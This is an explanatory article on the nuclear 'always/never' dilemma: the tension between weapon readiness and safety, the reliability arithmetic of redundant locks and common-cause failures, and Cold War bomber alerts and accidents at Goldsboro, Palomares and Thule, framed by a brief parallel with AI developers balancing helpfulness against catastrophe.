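# The always/never dilemma: nuclear readiness, weapon safety and the parallel with AI developers

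## What does the always/never requirement demand?

The always/never dilemma is the conflict between two demands that a government places on its nuclear forces. The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and they must never detonate or be used without that order. The United States faced this problem throughout the Cold War, when it kept bombers, missiles and submarines ready to attack the Soviet Union at short notice and had to protect the same weapons from fire, theft and disobedient officers. Companies that train the most capable AI models now face similar demands. Customers expect a model to do what they legitimately ask, and the public expects it never to cause or assist a disaster.

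### The two demands

The phrase "always/never" comes from Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University who studies relations between civilian leaders and the armed forces. He edited a history of coded weapon locks with Peter Stein, *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), then published his own book on civilian control of the American arsenal, *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), and an article on newer nuclear states, *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (1992). Scott Sagan credited the phrase to Feaver in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces. Narang (2020), who compares how states control their nuclear weapons, cites Feaver's article on newer nuclear states for the idea.

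Sagan sets out the two demands on pages 278 and 279 of that book, in a passage Milan reprints in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Under "always", political leaders told the military commands to be able to destroy a very wide range of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, at any time, whether the United States was striking first or responding to a catastrophic attack. Under "never", the same leaders wanted no serious weapon accidents, accidental detonations or unauthorised use. Sagan concluded that they had asked the commands to do the impossible. He thought the commands had done worse than the public knew but better than anyone should have expected, and he attributed their failures to the limits of what any organisation can do to keep dangerous operations safe, not to incompetence.

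Retaliation after an attack is the hardest part of "always". Bombers may be burning on their runways and the president may be dead, but the surviving crews still have to receive an order, believe it and carry it out. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Feaver (2017) explained this requirement in terms of deterrence. An opponent who believes that a clever first strike would leave the American arsenal unusable has a strong reason to strike first, and early in a crisis. Engineers usually want a machine to fail safe, meaning that it stops harmlessly when something goes wrong. A nuclear force that does this may, in Feaver's phrase, "fail impotent", and an opponent who knows this can try to cause the failure.

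The case for "never" rests on the harm a single failure could do. Feaver told the senators that one detonation would be a disaster in itself and might start an escalation that threatens civilisation. The requirement also covers more than explosions. Sagan counted a serious accident as a breach even if it produces no nuclear yield, and official standards cover theft, so a stolen weapon is a failure even if the thief cannot set it off.

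Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand, that civilian control be much stricter than for conventional weapons, and call the result a trilemma. The third demand matters most when a president authorizes commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, which helps meet "always" but somewhat weakens both "never" and civilian control.

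### The vocabulary of surety

Insiders speak of the "always/never rule", according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense handbook. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three American weapons laboratories, made a documentary titled *Always/Never* (Curry, 2010), which became public in 2014. Written requirements use more exact terms.

Reliability is the probability that a weapon works as designed when its use is authorised. Safety means preventing accidental nuclear detonation or the scattering of radioactive material. If an aircraft carrying a bomb catches fire, the bomb must not go off, and its plutonium should not escape in the smoke. A warhead that reaches its target and does not explode is a failure of reliability, but it can still be safe. In the handbook's terms, reliability concerns what must work, while safety concerns how things fail.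 A weapon must be reliable only in the "normal environments" it should meet between the depot and its target. It must be safe in those and also in "abnormal environments" such as a lightning strike, a shipboard fire or the impact of a bullet.

Security means preventing theft of a weapon or unauthorised physical access to it. It relies on fences, armed guards and the rule that nobody may be alone with a weapon. Use control means blocking unauthorised use by someone who already has the weapon. The standard example is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that keeps a weapon from being armed until the right code is entered. A soldier who seized a locked bomb could not fire it, though it would still be very dangerous. Use control has to meet both halves of the dilemma, because the same lock must open promptly for the rightful user. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon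 Surety Program* (2026), an order approved in August, requires features that allow timely authorised use while precluding or delaying unauthorised detonation.

Surety is the official term for safety, security and use control together. A surety review of a bomb would cover its behaviour in a fire, its guards and its lock in one study, since a change to any of them can affect the others. According to the handbook, however, the American nuclear community has no universally accepted definition of the term. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), the directive that governs the subject, surety measures must also ensure that weapon effectiveness does not degrade, so the term includes part of "always" although it mostly refers to "never".

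Across a whole nuclear force, positive control ensures that weapons can be used when ordered, for example through an aircraft that can send launch commands to missile silos after the ground command posts are gone. Negative control ensures that weapons cannot be used otherwise, for example through a launch code that missile crews must receive from outside. In the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications), Narang treats the balance a state strikes between the two as its answer to Feaver's problem.

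The word "positive" is confusing here. Strategic Air Command (SAC), the US Air Force command that ran the long-range bombers and land-based missiles from 1946 to 1992, used "positive control" for its rule that bombers turn back unless ordered to continue, although that rule is a form of negative control. In official directives, a "positive measure" is a device or procedure that prevents an accident or unauthorised act, so it too is usually a form of negative control.

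Both "always" and "never" turn into probabilities when planners use them. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examines an instruction of 2020 from US Strategic Command, the successor to SAC in planning for nuclear war. Its planners compute a weapon's probability of arrival (PA) as a product:

PA = PLS × WSR × PTP × (1 − PCLIP)

PLS is the chance that the weapon survives until launch. WSR, weapon system reliability, is the chance that the warhead detonates over its assigned point, leaving enemy action aside. PTP is the chance that it gets through the defences, and PCLIP is the chance that it strikes terrain on the way. With invented values of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9 for the first three and no danger from terrain, the product is about 0.77, so nearly one weapon in four would fail. The armed services separately estimate the chance that crews will receive a valid order and complete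 every step in time, but WSR does not include this estimate. Hayes objects that the overall probability of carrying out an order therefore remains unknown, and worries that commanders will trust the partial figure too much.

"Never" also allows some risk. The Department of Defense directive defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it won't happen, and designers work to numerical limits that are extremely small but above zero.

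### From order to detonation

Many things must happen before a nuclear weapon explodes as intended. The details and order vary by weapon, but the general sequence is as follows.

1. The president, who alone may authorise the use of American nuclear weapons, gives the order.
2. Command posts send it to the forces as a coded emergency action message, over satellite, airborne and ground links.
3. Crews receive and decode the message and authenticate it, which means checking that it really comes from the national command authority.
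4. Crews unlock the weapon or its launcher with the necessary codes.
5. Crews pre-arm the weapon, so that launch or release will start the sequence that leads to detonation. In modern designs a person must also supply a distinctive signal of intent, which the weapon itself does not store.
6. Crews launch the missile or release the bomb.
7. The weapon arms itself once its sensors register the flight that they should expect, for instance the acceleration of a rocket.
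8. The firing system sends energy to the detonators. The chemical explosive goes off and squeezes the nuclear core until a chain reaction releases the yield.

An enemy can defeat "always" by breaking this chain almost anywhere, whether by killing the president, cutting the links or destroying the launcher. Threats to "never" enter at particular points. A forged order has to pass step 3, and a soldier who takes a bomb without an order is stopped at step 4 if the bomb has a lock. An accident can happen without any of the earlier steps. Stray current from a damaged aircraft could reach the detonators directly, and a fire or hard impact can set off the chemical explosive with no electrical signal at all. In the Sandia slides *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, Brewer (2018) calls this last route the "back door". Coded locks therefore give little protection against fire,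 and a fireproof casing would not stop a rogue officer.

### Who wanted the weapons and who designed them

The United States split responsibility for its nuclear weapons between the military and a civilian agency. The military services said what weapons they needed, and then stored, maintained, guarded and stood ready to fire them. The civilian agency designed and built the warheads. This was the Atomic Energy Commission until the mid-1970s and, after a short-lived successor, the Department of Energy from 1977. Two of the agency's laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, competed to design the nuclear parts. A third, Sandia, was responsible for the non-nuclear parts, such as the firing system and the locks, and for fitting the whole weapon together.

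The services set out what they wanted from designers in two documents. The "military characteristics" specify the performance and physical features the Defense Department wants in a warhead. The "stockpile-to-target sequence" describes the conditions the weapon will meet between storage and its target, including plausible accidents. Safety features are negotiated as part of these requirements. The 2026 Department of Energy order lists the positions its nuclear weapons agency is to take when negotiating the military characteristics of a new or refurbished weapon.

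The services and the laboratories both have reason to care about "always" and "never". Sandia's engineers have to deliver a bomb that works, and Brewer's slides give both halves of the rule as the laboratory's job. The services have custody of a weapon for most of its life, and their crews would be the first to die in an accident. But the services were the customers, and they had the larger voice in the committees that weighed one demand against the other. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of an expert panel chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell, found that the service using a weapon always chaired the two standing groups that reviewed its safety, and that most of the groups' members reported to that service. The panel saw a conflict of interest, because officers' careers depended on that service. The Nuclear Weapons Council, which sat above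 these groups, had three members, two of them from the Defense Department. The panel wanted the third, from the Energy Department, to chair the council whenever it discussed safety.

### The official formula

A Defense Department directive of 8 February 1984 ranked military need above safety. It required the services and their suppliers to design, maintain, transport, store and employ nuclear weapons with "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", so safety could go only as far as those requirements allowed. If a service specified a missile warhead of a certain weight and yield, for example, and a less sensitive explosive would make it too heavy, the designers could keep the more dangerous explosive and still comply.

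The department's numerical safety limits, by contrast, set a minimum that a design has to meet, so in principle the formula decides only how much safety a weapon has beyond that minimum. In practice, the House Armed Services Committee panel found that many older weapons in the 1990 stockpile did not meet the design criteria of the time. It wrote that Cold War programmes had given priority to military requirements such as the highest yield for a given weight. Officials had felt less urgency about safety because they believed that existing designs and handling rules were safe enough.

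Energy Department policy of the same period called the protection of public health and safety a "paramount concern". The two departments shared responsibility for the same weapons but had different priorities in their policies, although the Energy Department's policy covered its own weapons programme, where nobody has to fire a weapon under attack. The panel proposed reversing the Defense Department's order of work, so that the laboratories would first design warheads as safe as physically possible and the government would then judge whether the penalties in weight, yield or convenience were militarily acceptable.

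The Defense Department kept its formula in its 2013 directive, as amended in 2022. The directive calls the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons "of paramount importance" and requires "maximum nuclear weapons surety, consistent with operational requirements".

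## Why do readiness and safety pull against each other?

The House Armed Services Committee panel accepted that military effectiveness and safety are "often somewhat at odds". They can conflict because any single device between an order and a detonation can fail in two ways. A lock on a bomb, for example, can stay shut when a proper order arrives, which is a failure of "always", or open when nobody has given an order, which is a failure of "never". Any test that separates a real signal from noise can make the same two kinds of mistake, which statisticians call type I and type II errors.

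Adjusting a weapon's lock to make accidental opening less likely usually makes it more likely to stay shut when it should open. If the lock needs a strong signal, stray current from a damaged aircraft is less likely to open it, but so is a genuine signal weakened by the damage. A more sensitive lock is more likely to open for either signal. No setting removes both errors unless the lock gets better at telling the two signals apart.

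### Two locks, then three

Some invented figures show how much extra locks can help. Suppose a lock opens with probability 0.99 on a proper order and 0.001 in an accident such as a fire or crash.

An engineer can fit two such locks in series, so that both must open before the weapon can fire. Both open on a proper order with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.980, and in an accident with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The second lock makes the accidental risk a thousand times smaller, but it doubles the chance that the weapon fails to fire when ordered, from 1 to about 2 per cent.

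The engineer can also fit the locks in parallel, so that either one is enough. The weapon then fails to respond only if both locks stick, so it works with probability 1 − 0.01², or 0.9999. But an accident could now open either lock, so the probability that an accident unlocks the weapon rises to about 0.002. Neither arrangement is better than the single lock on both measures.

Three locks can do so if any two of them suffice. On a proper order, either all three open or exactly two do:

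0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 0.9997

In an accident, at least two locks must open wrongly, and any of three pairs could do it, so the probability is about 3 × 0.001², or 0.000003. The trade-off is therefore strict only for a fixed design, and a government can ease it by paying for more parts. Those parts add weight, take up space and need maintenance. They also make the weapon more complex, because something has to count the locks that have opened, and that part can fail too. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, warn that the software that manages redundant parts is often complex enough to introduce errors of its own.

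Sandia's engineers multiply probabilities in the same way. They have to show that a weapon in an accident has at most a one in a million chance of a premature nuclear detonation. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, explains that they could hardly verify a single barrier that reliable, because they would have to test tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the weapons programme would ever build. They can verify a barrier that fails once in a thousand times, so they put two independent ones in series.

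### When one cause defeats every lock

Multiplying these probabilities is valid only if the locks fail independently. Suppose one accident in 10,000 defeats them all, perhaps because a fire melts every lock or because one factory built the same defect into each. The accidental figure then cannot fall below 0.0001, however many locks the engineer adds.

| Arrangement | Opens on a proper order | Opens in an accident, locks independent | Opens in an accident, with the shared cause added |
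|---|---|---|---|
| One lock | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| Two in series | 0.980 | 0.000001 | 0.000101 |
| Two in parallel | 0.9999 | 0.002 | 0.0021 |
| Any two of three | 0.9997 | 0.000003 | 0.000103 |
| Any three of five | 0.99999 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 |

Two locks in series are now about a hundred times more likely to both open by accident than in the simple calculation, and going from three locks to five adds almost no safety. Very little dependence between the locks is enough to cause this. In the table, the shared cause accounts for only about a tenth of the accidents that would open a single lock. Shared causes limit "always" in a similar way. If headquarters sends out the wrong code once in a thousand orders, the weapon will respond at most 999 times in a thousand, no matter how many locks are in parallel.

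Engineers call it a common-cause or common-mode failure when one event defeats several safeguards that were supposed to be independent. Wolfgang's example is a fuel fire, which sooner or later defeats both barriers, so designers need a further protection that works on a different principle. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011), by another Sandia engineer, draws a wider lesson from the accidents of the 1960s. Fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity can all occur in one accident, and designers should assume that they may come in the worst possible order.

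Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines after leaving Miami, because mechanics had fitted new oil plugs to each engine without the rubber sealing rings. The design writer Don Norman tells of a pilot who decided that his three engines could not all be failing because the chance was one in a million. Norman replies in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) that with some seven million flights a year, one in a million is not nearly good enough. The pilot's figure would also be wrong for engines maintained by the same mechanic, because one mistake can affect them all.

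Extra locks also give no protection when every part works as designed but the design is wrong. Donnell notes that a bomb falling from an aircraft that has broken up goes through essentially the same conditions as a bomb the crew released on purpose. This happened over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961. In such an accident, sensors that respond to a fall can all work perfectly and still indicate a proper release. Modern designs therefore also require the signal of human intent.

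### Redundancy among people

Martin Landau, a political scientist at the City University of New York, brought the idea of redundancy, or having more parts than a job strictly needs, from engineering into the study of government. His *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) opens with a flight on which the rudder had a problem. The pilot told him afterwards that the situation had been less ominous than it seemed, because he could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is very redundant.

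He thought it was a mistake for public administrators to cut every duplicate office. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reprints a passage in which he argues that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors. When two offices reach different answers, at least one of them must be wrong, and a single office gives no such warning.

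The rudder is an example of something that fails when people need it. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (C. F. Larry Heimann, 1993) builds on Landau's work to develop a theory of organisational reliability that covers both types of error, and applies it to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. For a launch decision, the two errors are flying an unsafe shuttle and grounding a safe one. If several offices must all approve a launch, they act like locks in series, and each extra veto makes an unsafe launch less likely and a needless delay more likely. If any one of several offices can approve it, they act like locks in parallel.

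Heimann's later book, *Acceptable Risks*, compared NASA with the Food and Drug Administration, which had to decide how quickly to release new AIDS drugs. Politicians tell such agencies not to hold back important technology, but also to prevent major accidents. Sagan found similar demands in the nuclear forces, although a bomber's failure to take off would do harm only in a war, while a delayed drug harms patients every day.

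People, unlike locks, might become careless when they have a backup. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, pointed out that earlier work on redundant agencies had treated their behaviour as given. In his model, the agencies have their own preferences and choose how much effort to make.

Sagan examined the problem at nuclear facilities in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the attacks of September 2001 had led experts to call for more guards. He accepted the engineers' result that unreliable parts can make a reliable system, but only if the parts are independent, a condition he includes in the passage reprinted in Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe*. He then described three ways in which extra guards might make a site less secure.

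- **Common-mode error.** Sagan's example is aircraft engines. A second engine keeps the aircraft flying if the first one stops, but each added engine is also one more that can catch fire, and a fire in one can destroy the whole aircraft. An extra guard is likewise one more person who might be working for the thieves.
- **Shirking.** People do less when they believe that others will do the job. Norman suspects this in the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, apparently caused by switches that somebody had installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews.
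- **Overcompensation.** People who feel safer take more risks. Dulac and colleagues report that the decision to launch Challenger in cold weather rested partly on trust in a second rubber seal behind the first. When the first seal failed, it led to the failure of the second.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75 per cent effective alone, and assumed that each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards succeed with probability 0.84, four do about as well as one, and six are useless. In a reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), the Harvard nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn showed that this result depends heavily on Sagan's assumption. If each added guard instead lowers effectiveness by 15 per cent of its previous value, the probability of success peaks at about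 0.92 with five guards and then declines slowly. With a 5 per cent reduction, it soon gets close to 1 and stays there.

Bunn also gave reasons why more guards might help. Guards at some American power plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stand and fight. It can also require two people to work together at critical posts. One traitor could be disastrous among five defenders but should make little difference among twenty. Bunn's main complaint was that there was no public data on how strong any of these effects were.

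Later evidence has settled only part of this. In a 2017 talk at Stanford, transcribed in CISAC's *Insider Threats*, Sagan said the exchange had made him and Bunn realise how little good empirical work existed on insiders. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. This supports Sagan's worry about guards as insiders, but it does not show that sites with larger guard forces lose more to theft.

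In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation in *How a System Backfires*, security improves at first as managers hire guards, then declines before it reaches the level they want. But the model holds the managers' capacity to supervise guards constant as the number of guards grows, and the decline follows largely from that assumption. The case for common-cause failure is stronger because it follows from the arithmetic and many accidents show it. Shirking and overcompensation are plausible, but nobody knows how large their effects are in a nuclear force.

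### Why readiness gets more attention

The two errors count equally in the arithmetic, but the people who run a nuclear force get daily feedback on readiness and almost none on safety. A commander can order a practice alert, see at once which crews are late, compare their times with last month's and promote the officers who did best. Nobody is promoted because a bomb did not explode, and a bomber that lands normally with an unsafe bomb looks the same as one carrying a safe bomb.

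If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts its true rate below 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. An air base can hold 300 practice alerts, and if none failed, this would show that crews probably fail less than 1 per cent of the time. By the count that Wolfgang and Donnell both use, the United States has had 32 nuclear weapon accidents and no nuclear detonation. The same rule gives an upper limit of 3/32, or about 9 per cent per accident, while the requirement is one in a million. The evidence is weaker still because in several of the accidents the bomb had no nuclear core. The true risk may have been far lower, but the reasons for thinking so come from engineering analysis rather than the accident record. Donnell adds that no number of destructive tests could establish this either, given the variety of possible accidents.

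A long period without incident can still feel like proof of safety. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 insider threats* describes how people have taken comfort in the belief, "justifiable or not", that an adverse nuclear event is improbable. Bunn makes a similar point about guards, who have to resist complacency while watching for events that almost never occur.

Norman adds a fourth problem to Sagan's three, and he attributes it to the best workers. Dedicated people know they have to finish the job on time, while an accident is only a risk and usually an improbable one. They therefore get round whatever slows them down, for example by propping a locked door open with a waste basket. Managers can unintentionally encourage this. Dulac and colleagues report that before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA gave its shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to the launch of a space station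 module, while managers continued to say that safety came first.

The contrast has limits. Drills measure readiness only indirectly, since no crew has practised under a real nuclear attack, and Bunn notes that mock assaults on nuclear sites lose realism because the defenders know when to expect them. Near misses and inspections give some information about safety, and a serious accident can reverse the pressure for a time. In a model by Weaver and Richardson, cited by Ghaffarzadegan, security officials under competing pressures keep shifting the threshold at which they act. Even so, officers get a readiness score every week but may go a whole career without a serious accident.

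### The cost of minutes

Every check also takes time. Suppose a missile crew has ten minutes between receiving a valid order and the arrival of enemy warheads, and needs seven of them to decode the order, authenticate it and launch. The crew has time for one additional two-minute check, but a second would make it impossible to launch in time, even if the new lock never jams. The planners' figure for weapon system reliability would not show this because it excludes crew timing. Extra staff can save some minutes by doing several checks at once, but nobody can authenticate an order before it arrives.

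Dulac and colleagues use civilian examples to show how much safety depends on spare time. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart so that they have time to correct a mistake before it causes a collision. A peacetime aircraft carrier can delay landings in bad weather or send its aircraft elsewhere. It could cut its accident rate further by landing aircraft more slowly, in perfect weather and with only its most experienced pilots, but then the crew would not be training for combat.

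In war a carrier loses much of this slack, and haste can cause either error. Dulac and colleagues mention the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake, as a sign that combat conditions degrade performance that is reliable in peacetime. A nuclear force that expects a surprise attack has to accept some of those conditions every day, because it does not know which day the attack will come.

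## How did readiness shape alert postures?

Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept part of its force on alert, armed and ready to launch within minutes, because its commanders feared losing their bombers on the ground in a surprise attack. One nuclear weapon can wreck every aircraft on an airfield, so a surprise attack would need only a few weapons for each base. In 1954 Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, warned that SAC's overseas bases were especially exposed. The danger grew in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile. A Soviet bomber needed hours to reach the United States, but a missile needed about 30 minutes, and the Arctic radars the United States then built would give about 15 minutes' warning.

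A base whose 15 bombers took several hours to fuel and arm would lose all of them in an attack that came with 15 minutes' warning. If five were kept loaded with their crews nearby, those five could escape. Buying another 15 bombers would not help unless some of them also stood ready, so SAC needed a larger share of its aircraft on alert more than it needed a larger fleet.

### Ground alert

SAC began its ground alert in October 1957. By 1960 it had a third of its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes, and President Kennedy raised the share to half in 1961. Crews lived for days at a time in quarters near the runway and ran to their aircraft when a klaxon sounded.

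A 1958 Joint Chiefs of Staff paper, described in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), required part of SAC to be on continual alert, "fully armed", so the bombs had to be aboard already. With older bombs, the nuclear core travelled separately until the crew inserted it. The sealed-pit weapons then entering service had the core built in, so every accident on alert would involve a complete weapon. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that if the chemical explosive went off in a crash, it would scatter plutonium and might force an evacuation. The Joint Chiefs called the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation a "negligible factor", and an officer briefing President Eisenhower in August 1958 told him the probability "approaches zero".

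A 1959 Sandia survey, apparently drafted by the physicist Carl Carlson, held that absolute safety was impossible while weapons had to be ready for use, and that the country was accepting some chance of an accident. Carlson worried that an accident might look like the start of a war, and that public and diplomatic reactions to one would force the United States to cut back its readiness. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, another Sandia paper, describes an official study that put the chance of an accidental detonation at one in 10 million over a weapon's lifetime in storage. For weapons on aircraft, the study put the chance that a hydrogen bomb would go off in any decade at one in five, and treated the detonation of an atomic bomb as certain.

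The prediction about atomic bombs was wrong. The estimate for hydrogen bombs, a one-in-five risk of a detonation per decade, is harder to dismiss. At that rate, the chance of getting through three decades without a detonation would be about even (0.8³ = 0.51), so the absence of one during the 34 years that SAC's bombers stood alert does not refute the estimate.

SAC had to practise its alert with real bombs. On 31 January 1958 a B-47 carrying one weapon ready for use was making a simulated take-off at an overseas base, apparently Sidi Slimane in Morocco. According to the official summary reprinted in the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), a wheel casting failed at about 30 knots, the tail hit the runway and a fuel tank ruptured. Firemen fought the blaze for ten minutes, the time allowed for that type of explosive, and then withdrew. The aircraft burned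 for seven hours. The explosive did not detonate, but there was some contamination close to the wreck. SAC temporarily suspended its exercise alerts.

The same kind of exercise caused the accident at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana on 8 December 1964. A B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons was taxiing on ice behind another aircraft, whose jet blast helped push it off the taxiway. The bomber's landing gear struck a concrete box and the plane caught fire. One of the three crew members died. Parts of all five weapons burned, but none produced a nuclear yield and the contamination stayed near the aircraft. Wolfgang thinks this accident was important because the bombs went from extreme cold to intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated.

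### Airborne alert

SAC also kept some armed bombers in the air at all times, where an attack on their bases could not catch them. It began testing this in 1958 and expanded it in 1961 into a routine known as Chrome Dome. About a dozen B-52s were usually airborne, on flights of around 24 hours towards the Soviet Union and back.

Even a very safe operation can produce accidents if crews repeat it often enough. SAC's bombers made twelve flights a day with about two mid-air refuellings each, or about 8,760 refuellings a year. At a hypothetical rate of one crash per 10,000 refuellings, SAC would lose nearly one armed bomber a year.

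The first major accident of this kind happened at Goldsboro, North Carolina, on 24 January 1961. A B-52 on an airborne alert flight broke up after its right wing failed. Three of its eight crew members died, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons, fell from the aircraft.

The bomb that engineers call Weapon 1 came down by parachute and landed almost intact. A Sandia safety review of 1987, quoted by Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, gives the sequence:

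1. The twisting of the bomb bay pulled out a pin that the crew would normally have removed with a cord from the cockpit.
2. As the bomb fell clear, a cable pulled away from it and a generator began to supply power.
3. Pressure switches responded to the fall, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on.
4. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the firing signal.
5. The arm/safe switch, which was still set to "safe", kept that signal from firing the weapon.

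Weapon 2 fell without its parachute opening and broke apart. Its high-voltage battery never came on, so it was much further from a nuclear detonation. But the impact turned the indicator on its arm/safe switch to "armed" and damaged the contacts the switch needed to work. The 1987 review reports that the bomb's chemical explosive detonated, while Wolfgang and Weaver report no explosion. Part of the bomb, containing highly enriched uranium, is still in the ground.

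### Was one switch enough?

The claim that a single switch prevented a catastrophe goes back at least to the physicist Ralph Lapp, according to *Brush with Catastrophe?*, an account of the accident published online in 2000. Lapp wrote soon after the accident that the fall had set off five of the six interlocking safety mechanisms. In 1969 the Sandia engineer Parker Jones corrected some of Lapp's details but kept his main conclusion. Jones wrote that three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms had failed to protect it, leaving "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch".

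Michael Maggelet, who has written a book on nuclear accidents from declassified records, rejects this account in *Goldsboro 19 steps away from detonation* (Maggelet, 2013). His answer to how close the bomb came to exploding is "Not at all." He argues that three switches stood between Weapon 1 and a detonation, and that the crew had to complete at least 19 checklist steps, from two separate positions, before they could pre-arm and drop a bomb. He adds that the arm/safe switch would turn only if a particular voltage and current were applied for a particular time.

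Sandia's February 1961 reports support Jones on the number of switches. According to the National Security Archive (2022), which published fuller versions of the reports, the engineers found that Weapon 1 went through its normal sequence until the arm/safe switch stopped it. Maggelet counts three switches, including a "trajectory arm" switch. But Sandia's account links trajectory arming to the start of the high-voltage battery, and Maggelet agrees that this battery came on in Weapon 1, so it is hard to see how that switch was still an independent barrier. The published accounts do not settle what the third switch was doing.

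Some official verdicts are nevertheless reassuring. An internal Sandia film about the accident includes both the view that the bomb had "worked exactly like designed" and the view that only one switch had prevented a nuclear detonation. In *Building the Bombs*, a Sandia history, Loeber (2002) judges that the safety systems of the time "had proved adequate". The weapons historian Chuck Hansen accepted that the bomb had completed three of its four arming steps, but considered a detonation impossible because nobody had thrown the cockpit switch and the crash had not moved it.

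The dispute is mostly about how far anyone should have trusted the last switch. A 28-volt signal from the aircraft operated it, and loose wires in a damaged aircraft might carry such a signal. The engineers in the Sandia film mention 30-odd incidents in which such switches had operated inadvertently. Maggelet replies that in those cases the weapons' firing circuits were never charged. At Goldsboro, the battery came on but the switch did not operate. A detonation required both kinds of failure in the same bomb. Nobody knows how likely that was, but the break-up of one aircraft could cause both.

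Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told a meeting in January 1963 that a nuclear explosion had been averted by "the slightest margin of chance". He cited the accident to argue against giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons.

Removing the lanyards that crews used to pull the safety pins from their bombs helped both readiness and safety. General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, had complained about the lanyards in 1959 because he thought other arrangements would work better in operations. At Goldsboro the lanyards pulled out pins that should have stayed in. Sandia's analysts recommended speeding up a modification, already under way, to remove them from this family of bombs on airborne alert.

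### Palomares and Thule

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 on airborne alert collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares, on the south coast of Spain. Seven of the 11 men on the two aircraft died, and the bomber's four hydrogen bombs fell from more than 28,000 feet. One bomb's parachute opened, and it landed fairly intact. Two others hit the ground without parachutes, and their chemical explosive detonated and scattered plutonium. (The National Security Archive counts three explosions, but Loeber and Weaver both give two.) The fourth fell into the sea, and the US Navy recovered it on 7 April from a depth of 2,500 feet, dented but not leaking. The United States shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation home for storage.

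McNamara wanted to end airborne alert after Palomares, but the military chiefs opposed him. They agreed to cut the flights from about 12 a day to four.

SAC used one of the remaining flights to keep a B-52 circling near the American base at Thule in Greenland, which had one of the large radars meant to give the 15 minutes' warning. If the station went silent, the crew could tell headquarters whether an attack had destroyed it or its communications had failed. On 21 January 1968 the bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed on the sea ice several miles from the base. One of its seven crew members died. The chemical explosive in all four of its bombs detonated and spread radioactive debris across the ice, and the clean-up removed some 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water.

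Loeber attributes the absence of any nuclear yield at Palomares and Thule to the bombs' one-point safety, which means that an explosion starting at any single point of the chemical explosive gives almost no nuclear yield. One-point safety gave no protection against the earlier danger at Goldsboro, where the bomb's own firing system was sending the signal that would have set off the explosive at all the right points together.

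The Thule crash also showed how a readiness measure could cause the error it was meant to prevent. The bomber was there to help headquarters avoid mistaking a broken link for an attack, but a single crash could have destroyed both the bomber and the radar station it was monitoring. Sagan pointed out in *The Limits of Safety* that if this had happened, or if one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, headquarters might have seen what looked like a Soviet strike.

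### What ending airborne alert cost

SAC stopped carrying nuclear weapons on airborne alert the day after the Thule crash. The Defense Department later gave three reasons, which the Center for Defense Information reprints: the accidents, particularly Palomares and Thule; the rising cost of keeping bombers in the air; and the arrival of missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly, which had taken over some of the bombers' most urgent tasks.

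By then SAC would lose little readiness by ending airborne alert. The first submarine armed with Polaris missiles went on patrol in November 1960. The first Minuteman missiles went on alert in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when American alert reached its peak. Minuteman burned solid fuel, so crews could launch it from an underground silo within minutes, while the earliest American intercontinental missiles took a long time to fuel. By the end of 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen and 41 missile submarines with 16 missiles each. If half the submarines were at sea, they carried about 320 missiles that the Soviet Union could not find. Four B-52s on airborne alert, with four bombs each, added 16 weapons.

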